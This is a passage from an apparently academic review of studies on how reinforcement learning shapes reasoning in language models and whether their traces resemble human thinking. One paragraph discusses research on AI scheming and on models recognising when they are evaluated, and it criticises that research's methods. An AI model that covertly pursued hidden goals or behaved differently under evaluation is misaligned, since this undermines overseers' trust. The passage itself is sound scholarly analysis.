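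Reinforcement learning found these shortcuts only when the pretraining text often applied several shortening rules in a row. When the researchers made such sequences rare, the shortcuts never became established. Nor did they become established in a control whose text contained as many shortening steps as a successful version but fewer in succession. This is the clearest case of combination among these studies, because the model had the individual rules and had seen them used one after another, but had not seen them merged.

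### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used fine-tuning to control which strategies a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had for solving arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model learned to solve both types by working forward through the operations, by working backward, or by either method at random. The researchers then used GRPO to train it on longer problems.

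| Methods learned before GRPO | Accuracy on longer problems before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 training steps to work forward when it had to find the result and backward when it had to find the starting number. The other two hardly improved on the type of problem that didn't suit their method, and neither developed the method it lacked. The backward-only model did get much better at backward reasoning, so training can also improve a strategy without changing how often the model uses it.

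The researchers then changed the mix of training problems. When 90% of them required finding the result, the model worked forward about 90% of the time. It had learned to match its method to the problem, but someone who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that reinforcement learning had amplified forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the rise in backtracking in DeepSeek's models could have a similar cause. To test this, researchers would need to compare the rise on problems where backtracking helps with the rise on problems where it doesn't. The evidence that OLMo-3 came to use "wait" more selectively after errors fits this account.

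Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models on chains of three to five linked problems. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two; being able to solve the individual problems was not enough. They note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it could previously use only separately. The result agrees fairly well with the string experiment, where a model also had to see steps in sequence before it could merge them.

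### Copying reflection and learning to use it

Reinforcement learning carried over to multiplication with longer numbers better than training on examples of reflection did, though one might expect both to work equally well if reinforcement learning mostly selects and arranges what is already there. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions that included errors, checks and corrections, and trained another with GRPO. Both trained on four-digit by five-digit products. On three-digit by five-digit products, the fine-tuned model scored 94% and the GRPO model 92%. On three by six digits, they scored 49% and 90%, and on three by nine, 0% and 34%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, but the last two gaps are far too large to be chance.

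The researchers describe each model by three probabilities. An attempt is correct with probability $p_s$, the model stops after a correct attempt with probability $p_C$, and it tries again after a wrong one with probability $p_W$. If these stay constant from one attempt to the next, the final accuracy is

$$\frac{p_s\,p_C}{1-p_s(1-p_C)-(1-p_s)\,p_W}$$

If a model gets 40% of attempts right, keeps every right answer, and rejects half of its wrong ones and tries again, its final answer will be right 57% of the time (0.4/0.7). The GRPO model still rejected roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong answers on much harder products. The imitator's rejection rate fell towards zero, so it still wrote as if it were checking its work but caught almost none of its errors.

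Zhao and colleagues conclude that the GRPO model generalised better mainly because of these decisions. By their own formula, better first attempts seem to have mattered about as much. To reach 90% on three-by-six-digit products while rejecting 60% of its wrong answers, the model's first attempts would have to be right about 78% of the time. If the imitator rejected almost none of its wrong answers, its first attempts were right about 49% of the time. On those assumptions, first attempts account for between half and 70% of the gap, depending on which factor one changes first. The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether GRPO created the habit of checking or the model already had it.

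### From small tasks to large models

The toy results carry over best as proof that reinforcement learning can merge steps into procedures that the starting model almost never produces. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the result by training the pretrained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it single steps written in unfamiliar symbols, so that it couldn't easily draw on what it already knew. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any of these in 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights complete solutions is therefore too strong as a general rule.

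It is harder to say that the same thing happened in R1-Zero. In the string and circuit tasks, the token limit made shortcuts necessary, and the new strategies compressed several steps into one. R1-Zero had a limit of tens of thousands of tokens, and its responses grew longer, with more rechecking. Experiments in which reinforcement learning shortens a procedure therefore provide little evidence about where a habit of rechecking comes from.

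The limits that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found may not apply to large models either. Their model had two methods to choose from, and training lasted at most 1,000 steps. A large base model has been pretrained on millions of worked solutions, so it has far more methods to select from and far more parts to combine. This makes selection a likely explanation for much of what reinforcement learning does to such a model, and makes creation almost impossible to demonstrate. Abdulsalam and colleagues could verify that the pretraining text in the string language contained no shortcuts. To show that reinforcement learning created backtracking in a model trained on trillions of tokens, someone would have to remove the examples of people changing their minds and pretrain the model again.

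## What "humanlike" means and how to measure it

The remaining claim is that a model's reasoning resembles human reasoning. Any two solvers resemble each other in some way, if only because they work on the same problem. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify which people the model resembles, in what ways, and how closely.

### Degrees of resemblance

Resemblance comes in degrees, listed here from weakest to strongest for a person and a model that are both multiplying whole numbers.

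| Degree | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" | Both write "wait" |
| Same mix of behaviours | The share of the work that goes to calculating, checking, backtracking and so on | Both spend a fifth of their steps checking |
| Same order and timing | The points at which each behaviour occurs | Both check just after adding up the rows |
| Same response to difficulty and manipulation | What slows them down and which mistakes they make | Both slow down when they have to carry, and both forget the same carries |
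| Same algorithm | The representations and the procedure that works on them | Both multiply digit by digit, shift the rows and add |

A match near the top of the table is weak evidence for a match further down, since two solvers can both write "wait" and have little else in common. A model could also match people further down without matching them near the top, for example if it reasons without writing but makes the same mistakes they do.

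Mistakes are informative because different methods fail in different ways. You can multiply 23 by 12 by adding up twelve 23s, or by multiplying 23 by 2 and by 10 and then adding 46 and 230. Both methods give 276, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one someone used. But someone who loses count of the 23s may get 253 or 299, while someone who forgets the zero in 230 gets 69. The methods also slow down for different reasons. Going from 23 × 12 to 23 × 19 means seven more additions for someone adding up 23s, but no more digits to multiply for someone using long multiplication.

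The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis are a standard way to describe such differences. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level its physical machinery. Repeated addition and long multiplication are the same at the computational level but different at the algorithmic level. A brain and a computer chip differ at the implementation level whatever they compute. In the table, only "same algorithm" is a claim about Marr's algorithmic level. The claims above it describe behaviour, which is at best evidence about the algorithm.

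Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, add a level between the computational and algorithmic levels. It concerns which procedures a solver chooses, given the task and limited time and effort. Most claims about humanlike strategies belong at this level. A person and a model might check a multiplication the same way, but if the person checks only when unsure and the model checks after every line, they have different strategies.

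### Which humans?

People also reason differently from one another. The stronger problem solvers Schoenfeld studied monitored their progress in a way that many of his students didn't. Li and colleagues cite research showing that experts start from a problem's underlying principles, while novices start from its surface features. A model that constantly assesses its own progress may therefore resemble an expert but not the average student.

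Textbook solutions don't record anyone's thinking, because the author usually knows the answer already and leaves out the false starts. A base model trained on many such solutions may write very humanlike text that doesn't look much like human problem solving. If reinforcement learning then makes the model check and backtrack more, its output becomes less like a textbook solution and more like a transcript of a person thinking aloud.

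Researchers also need to know how much people differ from one another on the same measure. If two groups of students differ from each other as much as the model differs from either group, the model is as humanlike as that measure can show.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li and colleagues made the largest comparison of the content of human and model traces. Their taxonomy has 28 elements in four groups:

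- four properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence
- five controls, such as managing goals and being aware of one's own limits
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by time
- twelve operations, such as verification and backtracking

GPT-4.1 scored every trace on every element as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers then adjusted the scores for length, because longer traces contain more of nearly every element.

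They applied this scheme to 192,212 model traces, but the comparison with people uses far fewer. Participants recruited online thought aloud while working on 30 problems, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models solved the same problems once each, producing 450 traces. Ten of the problems were well-structured story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases.

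In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. One participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both blamed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant used 285 words and talked about feeling hurt and needing reassurance, while the model used 744 words and discussed the friendship as an outside observer.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. Steps arranged in a definite order, which the researchers call sequential organisation, scored 67.0% higher in models. People scored higher on context awareness (by 21.6%) and self-awareness (by 7.5%). These overall figures hide large differences between correct and incorrect traces:

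| Element (average score) | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Verification of steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The published averages imply that about 79% of the model traces ended in a correct answer, compared with about 38% of the human ones. Correct traces contain more of most elements in both groups, so the overall comparison partly reflects the models' higher success rate. Among correct traces, the models' lead in sequential organisation shrinks from 67% to 26%, and the difference in self-awareness reverses, with models at 0.87 and people at 0.82. People score higher on self-awareness overall because of their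 wrong answers, where they sometimes said things like "I am not good at this type of problems."

The difference in coherence is more robust. People's reasoning became much less coherent when it went wrong, but the models' reasoning stayed nearly as coherent as when it was right. Someone reading a model's trace is therefore less likely to notice a failure. Models also verified and backtracked much less in their incorrect traces, while people backtracked about equally often whether they were right or wrong. More checking wouldn't necessarily have corrected the models' wrong answers, because many may have come from open-ended problems, where there is less to check.

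People and models also responded differently to open-ended problems. On these, people scored 0.09 higher for goal management and 0.11 higher for self-awareness than on well-structured problems, while models scored 0.39 and 0.16 lower. Models also did much less verification and evaluation on open-ended problems, whereas people did about as much on both kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves mainly where an answer can be recomputed. That would be consistent with training on verifiable rewards, but equally consistent with copying traces that mostly solved problems with checkable answers.

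The researchers also examined the order of elements in the larger collection of model traces. Models most often began by reasoning forward from the known facts, doing so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. The opening most strongly associated with success was picking out the relevant details of the problem, which is how people usually began on the diagnosis problems and open-ended cases. When Li and colleagues added instructions based on the successful order to the prompt, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended and other ill-structured problems. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points across all types of problem, perhaps because following the plan was too demanding for them.

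Several features of the study make the comparison with people uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that people thinking aloud leave well-practised steps unsaid. The greater density of elements in model traces may therefore reflect the difference between speech and text. GPT-4.1 is also a questionable coder, because it overcounted verification in the earlier sentence-by-sentence study of R1. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers in this study. When a problem had no definite solution, it compared each answer with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this comparison may have favoured answers that read like a model's.

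The choice of models is a bigger obstacle to determining what reinforcement learning did. Six of the 15 models learned to reason by distillation from R1, and most of the others also trained on reasoning traces. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made any model more humanlike. Li and colleagues propose that future work apply their taxonomy to checkpoints from different stages of training, which would address this problem.

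### Thinking time

Another way to compare people and models is to measure the length of the traces, regardless of their content. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the published version covered seven types of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, were the most demanding for both people and models.

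Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens R1 used averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across types. The higher figure compares averages for only a few types of problem, some of which are obviously harder than others. The lower figure is more informative, and implies that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a type.

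This is a fairly general resemblance in how people and models respond to difficulty. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two by almost any method, so very different solvers could slow down on the same problems. Researchers who have extended the finding accept this. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), on problems of inferring an explanation, describes the match as an empirical phenomenon that may arise because people and models face similar constraints. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), on content moderation decisions, notes that correlations don't establish a connection at the algorithmic level.

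A match on a more unusual pattern would be better evidence. Hu and Wang looked for one in arithmetic. People took significantly longer over problems that required carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed much the same pattern, but those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B didn't. The parallel is suggestive, but finding a significant effect in only one format doesn't establish that the effect differs between formats, for people or for models.

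Hu and Wang also varied the models' reasoning effort, and the match with people stayed almost the same at low, medium and high settings. This is limited evidence that the match doesn't depend on effort, because the setting barely changed the length of many traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low.

The same problems can also be hard for both people and models, even if the two respond to difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Models wrote somewhat more on the grid puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.30. But people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models wrote more when they failed.

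Some people seem to have given up early. They made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep going, and their failed traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. Counting those words could therefore make a model look more humanlike on failed attempts, where its decision to continue is least like a person's.

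Wang found a similar pattern in intuitive reasoning. The result for relational reasoning was less clear, and each model made only five to eight errors there. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the analysis compares different models on the same problem rather than one model's correct and incorrect attempts at it. The tendency to write more when wrong also doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning on reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which Wang included as a model without a separate thinking trace, also wrote more when it was wrong on relational problems.

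### The same mistakes

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared the mistakes of 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday situations. In one question, there is coffee on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder.

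People answered 71% of the main set of questions correctly, and the models tended to do worse on the questions that people more often got wrong. For Gemma-4-12B, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89 across question categories. The researchers also tested how humanlike the model was by comparing how well it and the average human answer predicted an individual's choices. The model did about as well as the average human answer in 15 of 22 combinations of category and format.

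This is a closer resemblance than a match in thinking time, but it doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more humanlike. R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and matched people less well than Gemma did, because it avoided mistakes that people often made. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) had already reported humanlike biases that appeared in earlier models and disappeared in ChatGPT. If a humanlike reasoner has to make human mistakes, training that rewards only correct answers should eventually make a model less humanlike.

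Although R1 made fewer of people's mistakes, it still wrote longer traces on questions that people more often got wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan found this relationship even after allowing for the type of question and another model's answers. Each doubling of trace length went with a drop of about two percentage points in human accuracy, assuming they used natural logarithms. They call trace length a better predictor than the other model's output, but their regression table suggests the reverse. The $t$ statistic, which compares an effect with its uncertainty, is 7.0 for the output and −3.3 for trace length.

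The study also comes closer than most to testing for a shared algorithm. Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to details, such as whether a question mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others to abstract relations, such as "north of". Switching off the detail-sensitive heads reduced the match between the models' answers and people's much more than switching off the abstract ones. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. They have causal evidence about the models, but they can't run the same experiment on people, so their conclusion about people still rests on behaviour.

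### Fitting people and models with the same parameters

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game that reveals more about how a player decides. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the biased one.

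Each button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If the player presses button A and sees red, the probability for A becomes

$$\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.5}=0.375$$

The researchers can calculate this ideal belief after every press, so they can separate losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

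People won about 61% of their games, similar to the best models, while perfect play would win 67.8%. When Guiomar and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, losses from wrong conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, and losses from poor button choices fell by 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model lost more than people did from poor button choices.

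The researchers then fitted the same behavioural model to the choices of people and language models. One parameter, $\beta$, describes memory. When $\beta$ is positive, evidence from $n$ rounds ago counts for $e^{-\beta n}$ of its original weight. If $\beta=0.5$, a result from three rounds ago counts for about 22%. When $\beta$ is zero, all evidence counts equally, and when it is negative, earlier evidence counts more. Other parameters describe how closely choices follow beliefs, whether the player favours certain buttons, and how the player handles temporarily unavailable buttons. Guiomar and colleagues report that extended reasoning made models more humanlike in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices.

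Similar parameters are better evidence of a shared strategy than similar scores, because two players can both win 61% of their games for different reasons. But people played fairly close to the best possible level, so a weak model will tend to become more like them simply by improving. Different algorithms can also produce choices that fit the same parameters. The shift came from raising the reasoning effort of models that had already been trained, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning changed.

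### Resemblance learned from text

Models imitate human writing in pretraining, and often again in fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so humanlike reasoning they learned from text can look like an effect of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a researcher labels every step in a set of traces as checking, backtracking or plain calculation. The shares below are invented.

| | Checking | Backtracking | Calculation | Distance from people |
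|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After trace fine-tuning instead | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

For the base model, this is half of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.35, or 0.35, so 35% of its steps would need a different label to match the human mix. Li and colleagues use the same formula to compare how reasoning is divided among the 28 elements in different traces.

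Reinforcement learning cuts the distance between the model and people from 0.35 to 0.25, but the model goes from checking and backtracking less than people do to doing both more than they do. The distance alone doesn't show this, so researchers should report the shares as well.

Because of the overshoot, the result also depends on which checkpoint the researcher tests. If all three shares changed at a steady rate during training, a checkpoint seven-twelfths of the way through would have shares of about 0.304, 0.196 and 0.500, and its distance from people would be only 0.004. Someone who tested only that checkpoint might conclude that reinforcement learning had led the model to settle on the human mix, when further training would move the model away from it.

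Trace fine-tuning produces the closest match of the finished models, even though it never rewarded the model for solving a problem. A researcher who found a distance of 0.04 in a published reasoning model, without knowing its training method, could easily attribute the match to reinforcement learning.

Real models don't necessarily follow this pattern, and a model that imitates the human mix of behaviours may still use them in the wrong places. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared trace length with human response times on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks.

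| Model or group | Average correlation with people's times |
|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models | 0.53 |
| Six models of the same families and sizes, distilled from R1 | 0.34 |

On this measure, the models that had imitated R1 were less humanlike than ordinary instruction-tuned models. They wrote long traces in R1's style but were worse at matching the length to the problem's difficulty. A test based on style would have ranked them much higher.

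Hu and colleagues conclude that humanlike thinking costs emerge from reinforcement learning and that imitation doesn't transmit them. The drop after distillation supports the claim about imitation better than the claim about reinforcement learning. The ordinary models already reached 0.53, so a large part of the resemblance doesn't depend on R1's kind of training. R1 is also far larger than the distilled models, and its own training included hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it shares R1's base model, and it differs from R1 by only 0.08. The researchers didn't test the base model itself, so they can't say how much of the resemblance it already had.

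Their explanation for the drop is also incomplete. They found that distillation multiplied the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44, and they suggest that the distilled models lengthen everything by a fixed factor, regardless of difficulty. But the correlations use the logarithm of trace length, so a fixed factor would add the same amount to every logarithm and leave the correlation unchanged. For the correlation to fall from 0.53 to 0.34, the distilled models must lengthen their traces by a larger factor on some problems than on others.

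## The case against human terms, and the replies

Researchers routinely call the traces a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking", words that suggest a likeness to people before anyone has measured one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should stop attributing human qualities to these traces, which they call "intermediate tokens".

Critics argue that describing a model's trace in human terms implies that the trace resembles the steps a person would take, and so shows readers how the model reached its answer. They find little evidence for this and some against it, and conclude that the terms mislead both researchers and users.

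### What the words imply

"Backtracking" has a technical meaning that doesn't suggest a resemblance to people, though "thinking" does suggest one. A program that solves sudoku puzzles may write a 3 in an empty square, carry on until two 3s clash, erase everything since that guess and try a 4. Programmers call this backtracking, and nobody takes the word to mean that the program reconsidered as a person would. Kambhampati and colleagues use human terms themselves. They call programs that check answers "verifiers" and write that R1 will "babble" for pages.

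The literature review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates "as-if" descriptions of what a system does from claims that it has intentions or understanding. "Backtracking" and "verification" can be as-if descriptions with fairly clear definitions. The objection to human terms is much stronger against "thinking" and "aha" because they have no agreed technical definition.

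### Whether the resemblance is real

Much of the evidence against a resemblance comes from the group's own experiments, including the maze experiment in which models did well after training on shuffled traces. In another experiment, the group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct final answers did better than models trained on correct traces. The group also tested whether longer traces indicate more effort by giving an open grid to a model trained on complicated mazes. The search algorithm that the model had learned from would need very few steps to solve the grid. The model failed and often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it reached its length limit.

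The open-grid result suggests that a trace's length can be a poor guide to difficulty. Kambhampati and colleagues say that traces don't have to have an interpretable meaning, and that any meaning they do have may be a coincidence, because the training data contained similar explanations. They don't claim that every trace is meaningless. They also say that their main argument is about whether the steps lead logically to the answer, not whether traces are humanlike, which they consider hard to pin down.

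That is easier to defend, but it doesn't support their advice that researchers should stop looking for meaning in traces that a user could understand. If some steps are meaningful and others aren't, researchers have to look in order to tell them apart. Du and colleagues found two similar self-checks in a single trace, one that did nothing and one that exposed a sign error. (The advice doesn't cover research on how the tokens help the model itself, such as Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiments.)

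They also argue that "aha" doesn't mark a sudden change of mental state in a model the way it does in a person. They say a model has no such state, because after it writes "aha", its next step differs from the previous one only in having one more token to read.

This is right about the input, but it leaves out the computation that produced the word. A model processes the whole text through many layers before choosing each token, and later steps can draw on the results. If it has just processed something that conflicts with its answer, its internal activity may change before it writes anything about the conflict. Goodfire's probes seem to have detected a case of this, when R1's predicted answer to the Python question changed at about the point where R1 began writing about the two versions. So the way these models work doesn't rule out a sudden change, and whether one accompanies a given "aha"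 has to be tested.

### Whether the words mislead researchers

Kambhampati and colleagues give several examples of research they think went wrong because of human terms. Some researchers praised longer traces as a sign that models were learning to reason, and others then praised shorter ones as a sign that models were learning to reason efficiently. Searchformer's developers claimed that their model, which was trained on records of the A* search algorithm, became "more optimal" than A* because it wrote shorter records, but a shorter record may just leave steps out.

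Their example from DeepSeek is weaker. They write that R1-Zero's accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on readable traces. That fits the first intermediate version of R1, but the finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero.

Human terms have also led to useful experiments. Kambhampati and colleagues criticise Gandhi and colleagues for attributing behaviours such as backtracking to models from their traces. But Gandhi and colleagues defined those behaviours, taught them to a Llama model and found that it then gained far more from reinforcement learning. Renaming the behaviours wouldn't have improved the experiment. A researcher who called a trace's length its "intermediate token count" could mistake it for progress just as easily. Human terms may well make such mistakes more tempting, but a list of mistakes can't show how many the terms caused.

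### What traces do to readers

The claim about users is easier to test, and the same group has tried. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates online and showed them R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 25, and each group saw different material with the answers.

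| Shown with R1's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. The position paper goes further, citing the study as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. But people who saw R1's trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted considerably more of the right ones. On these figures, traces helped a little. However, Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for them, and each acceptance rate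 rests on about 100 judgements, so even a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

Other results from the study give better reason to worry. When people said that a trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although nearly half of those answers were wrong. When they said it didn't help, they accepted 36%. People may also call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer, so the difference doesn't establish that the trace persuaded them. More strikingly, they found the traces helpful in this sense 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided arguments, even though a different model wrote those arguments afterwards and they couldn't have recorded how R1 reached its answers.

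Palod and colleagues varied what people saw, but none of this tests the effect of the vocabulary itself. To test that, researchers could show everyone the same trace and vary only whether the screen calls it "reasoning" or "intermediate output", or whether the text includes remarks like "wait" and "aha".

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that words like "reasoning", and traces written in the first person, encourage people to see the system as something with a mind. People can then treat it as something that could make a judgement for them. But the researchers call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference, because people don't defer to everything that thinks. You wouldn't ask most humans to calculate a drug dose, for example. On this account, people defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do.

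This is a sensible distinction, but it rests on argument and other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Lack and colleagues introduce their central worry, that such misconceptions are making people defer to AI, with the word "anecdotally". They also say that showing a trace doesn't necessarily increase deference. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but that concerns summaries of web pages, and people may have other reasons for not clicking. A more relevant study they cite found that explanations can raise trust in an AI system even when their content is random. If so, having an explanation may matter more than how human it sounds.

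They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. The user study gives some reason to hesitate, since people who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

### Lessons from ape language

Psychologists had a similar dispute over whether apes could learn language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that research with recent work on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want.

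In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers in this field wrote down the most impressive moments but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, instead documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and counted the signs. He had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for its wild relatives, but the videos showed that trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Terrace also suspected that Nim signed almost at random until food or tickles arrived. One 16-sign string began "Give orange me give eat orange" and continued in much the same way. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

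Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, studies without control conditions or clear theories, and descriptions that assume the model has intentions. For example, one team found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations and concluded that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

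The warning about anecdotes also applies to reflection. Like "water bird", DeepSeek's algebra passage is a single striking example, with no figure for how often such passages appear or help solve the problem. A count would include failures, such as the base model that wrote "Aha!" and then misapplied a trigonometric formula. Cueing is a problem here too, since R1-Zero's template describes an assistant that thinks, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's crossword prompt supplied the words for reconsidering. GRPO's reward is roughly comparable to Nim's oranges, because it goes to every token in a successful response, including any "wait" that did not help.

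Missing controls are much easier to add with language models. Nobody could raise Washoe again without the lessons, but researchers can test the base model on the same problems or repeat the training with random rewards.

The objection to mental language applies only partly to claims about reasoning strategies. Summerfield and colleagues point out that to show a model is deceiving someone, researchers have to establish that it represents the facts accurately while giving false information. Showing that a model backtracked only requires finding the place in its trace where it dropped one approach and returned to an earlier point. But "the model knows it made a mistake" is open to the same objection as "the model knows it is being tested". Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after planted errors than after correct steps. This shows that the model can distinguish the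 two, but many people mean more than that by "knows".

The two cases also differ in what a negative result would show. Terrace's counts undermined the claim that apes could use language at all. If every "wait" in R1's traces turned out to be useless, R1 would still solve the same problems, and researchers would only need another explanation of how it solves them.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have long used Morgan's canon, the rule that you shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. It is named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched Tony find the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought the dog understood latches.

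When a model writes "wait" after a mistake, the canon favours explaining this as a verbal habit. If it were only a habit, "wait" would be equally common after correct steps, and in OLMo-3 it isn't. At least two explanations remain. The model may have learned what kinds of text tend to come before a correction, or it may recompute the step and compare the results.

It isn't obvious which of these is lower. Morgan had in mind a scale of psychological evolution and development, and language models have no place on it. If "lower" means "simpler", the answer depends on how you measure simplicity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a system that looks up memorised sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. The lookup system has to store more, even though looking up an answer sounds like the lower process. A table of every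 sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the method taught in schools needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

Researchers can often settle such a case without deciding which process is lower. If they ask both systems to add two six-digit numbers, the one with the lookup table will fail. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Morgan's canon is useful as a reminder to test the duller explanation, but it can't establish which explanation is true.

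The philosopher Cameron Buckner recommends pairing the canon with David Hume's principle that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. If habit might explain why a model writes "wait", researchers should also ask how often it explains why people say it.

### Fair comparisons

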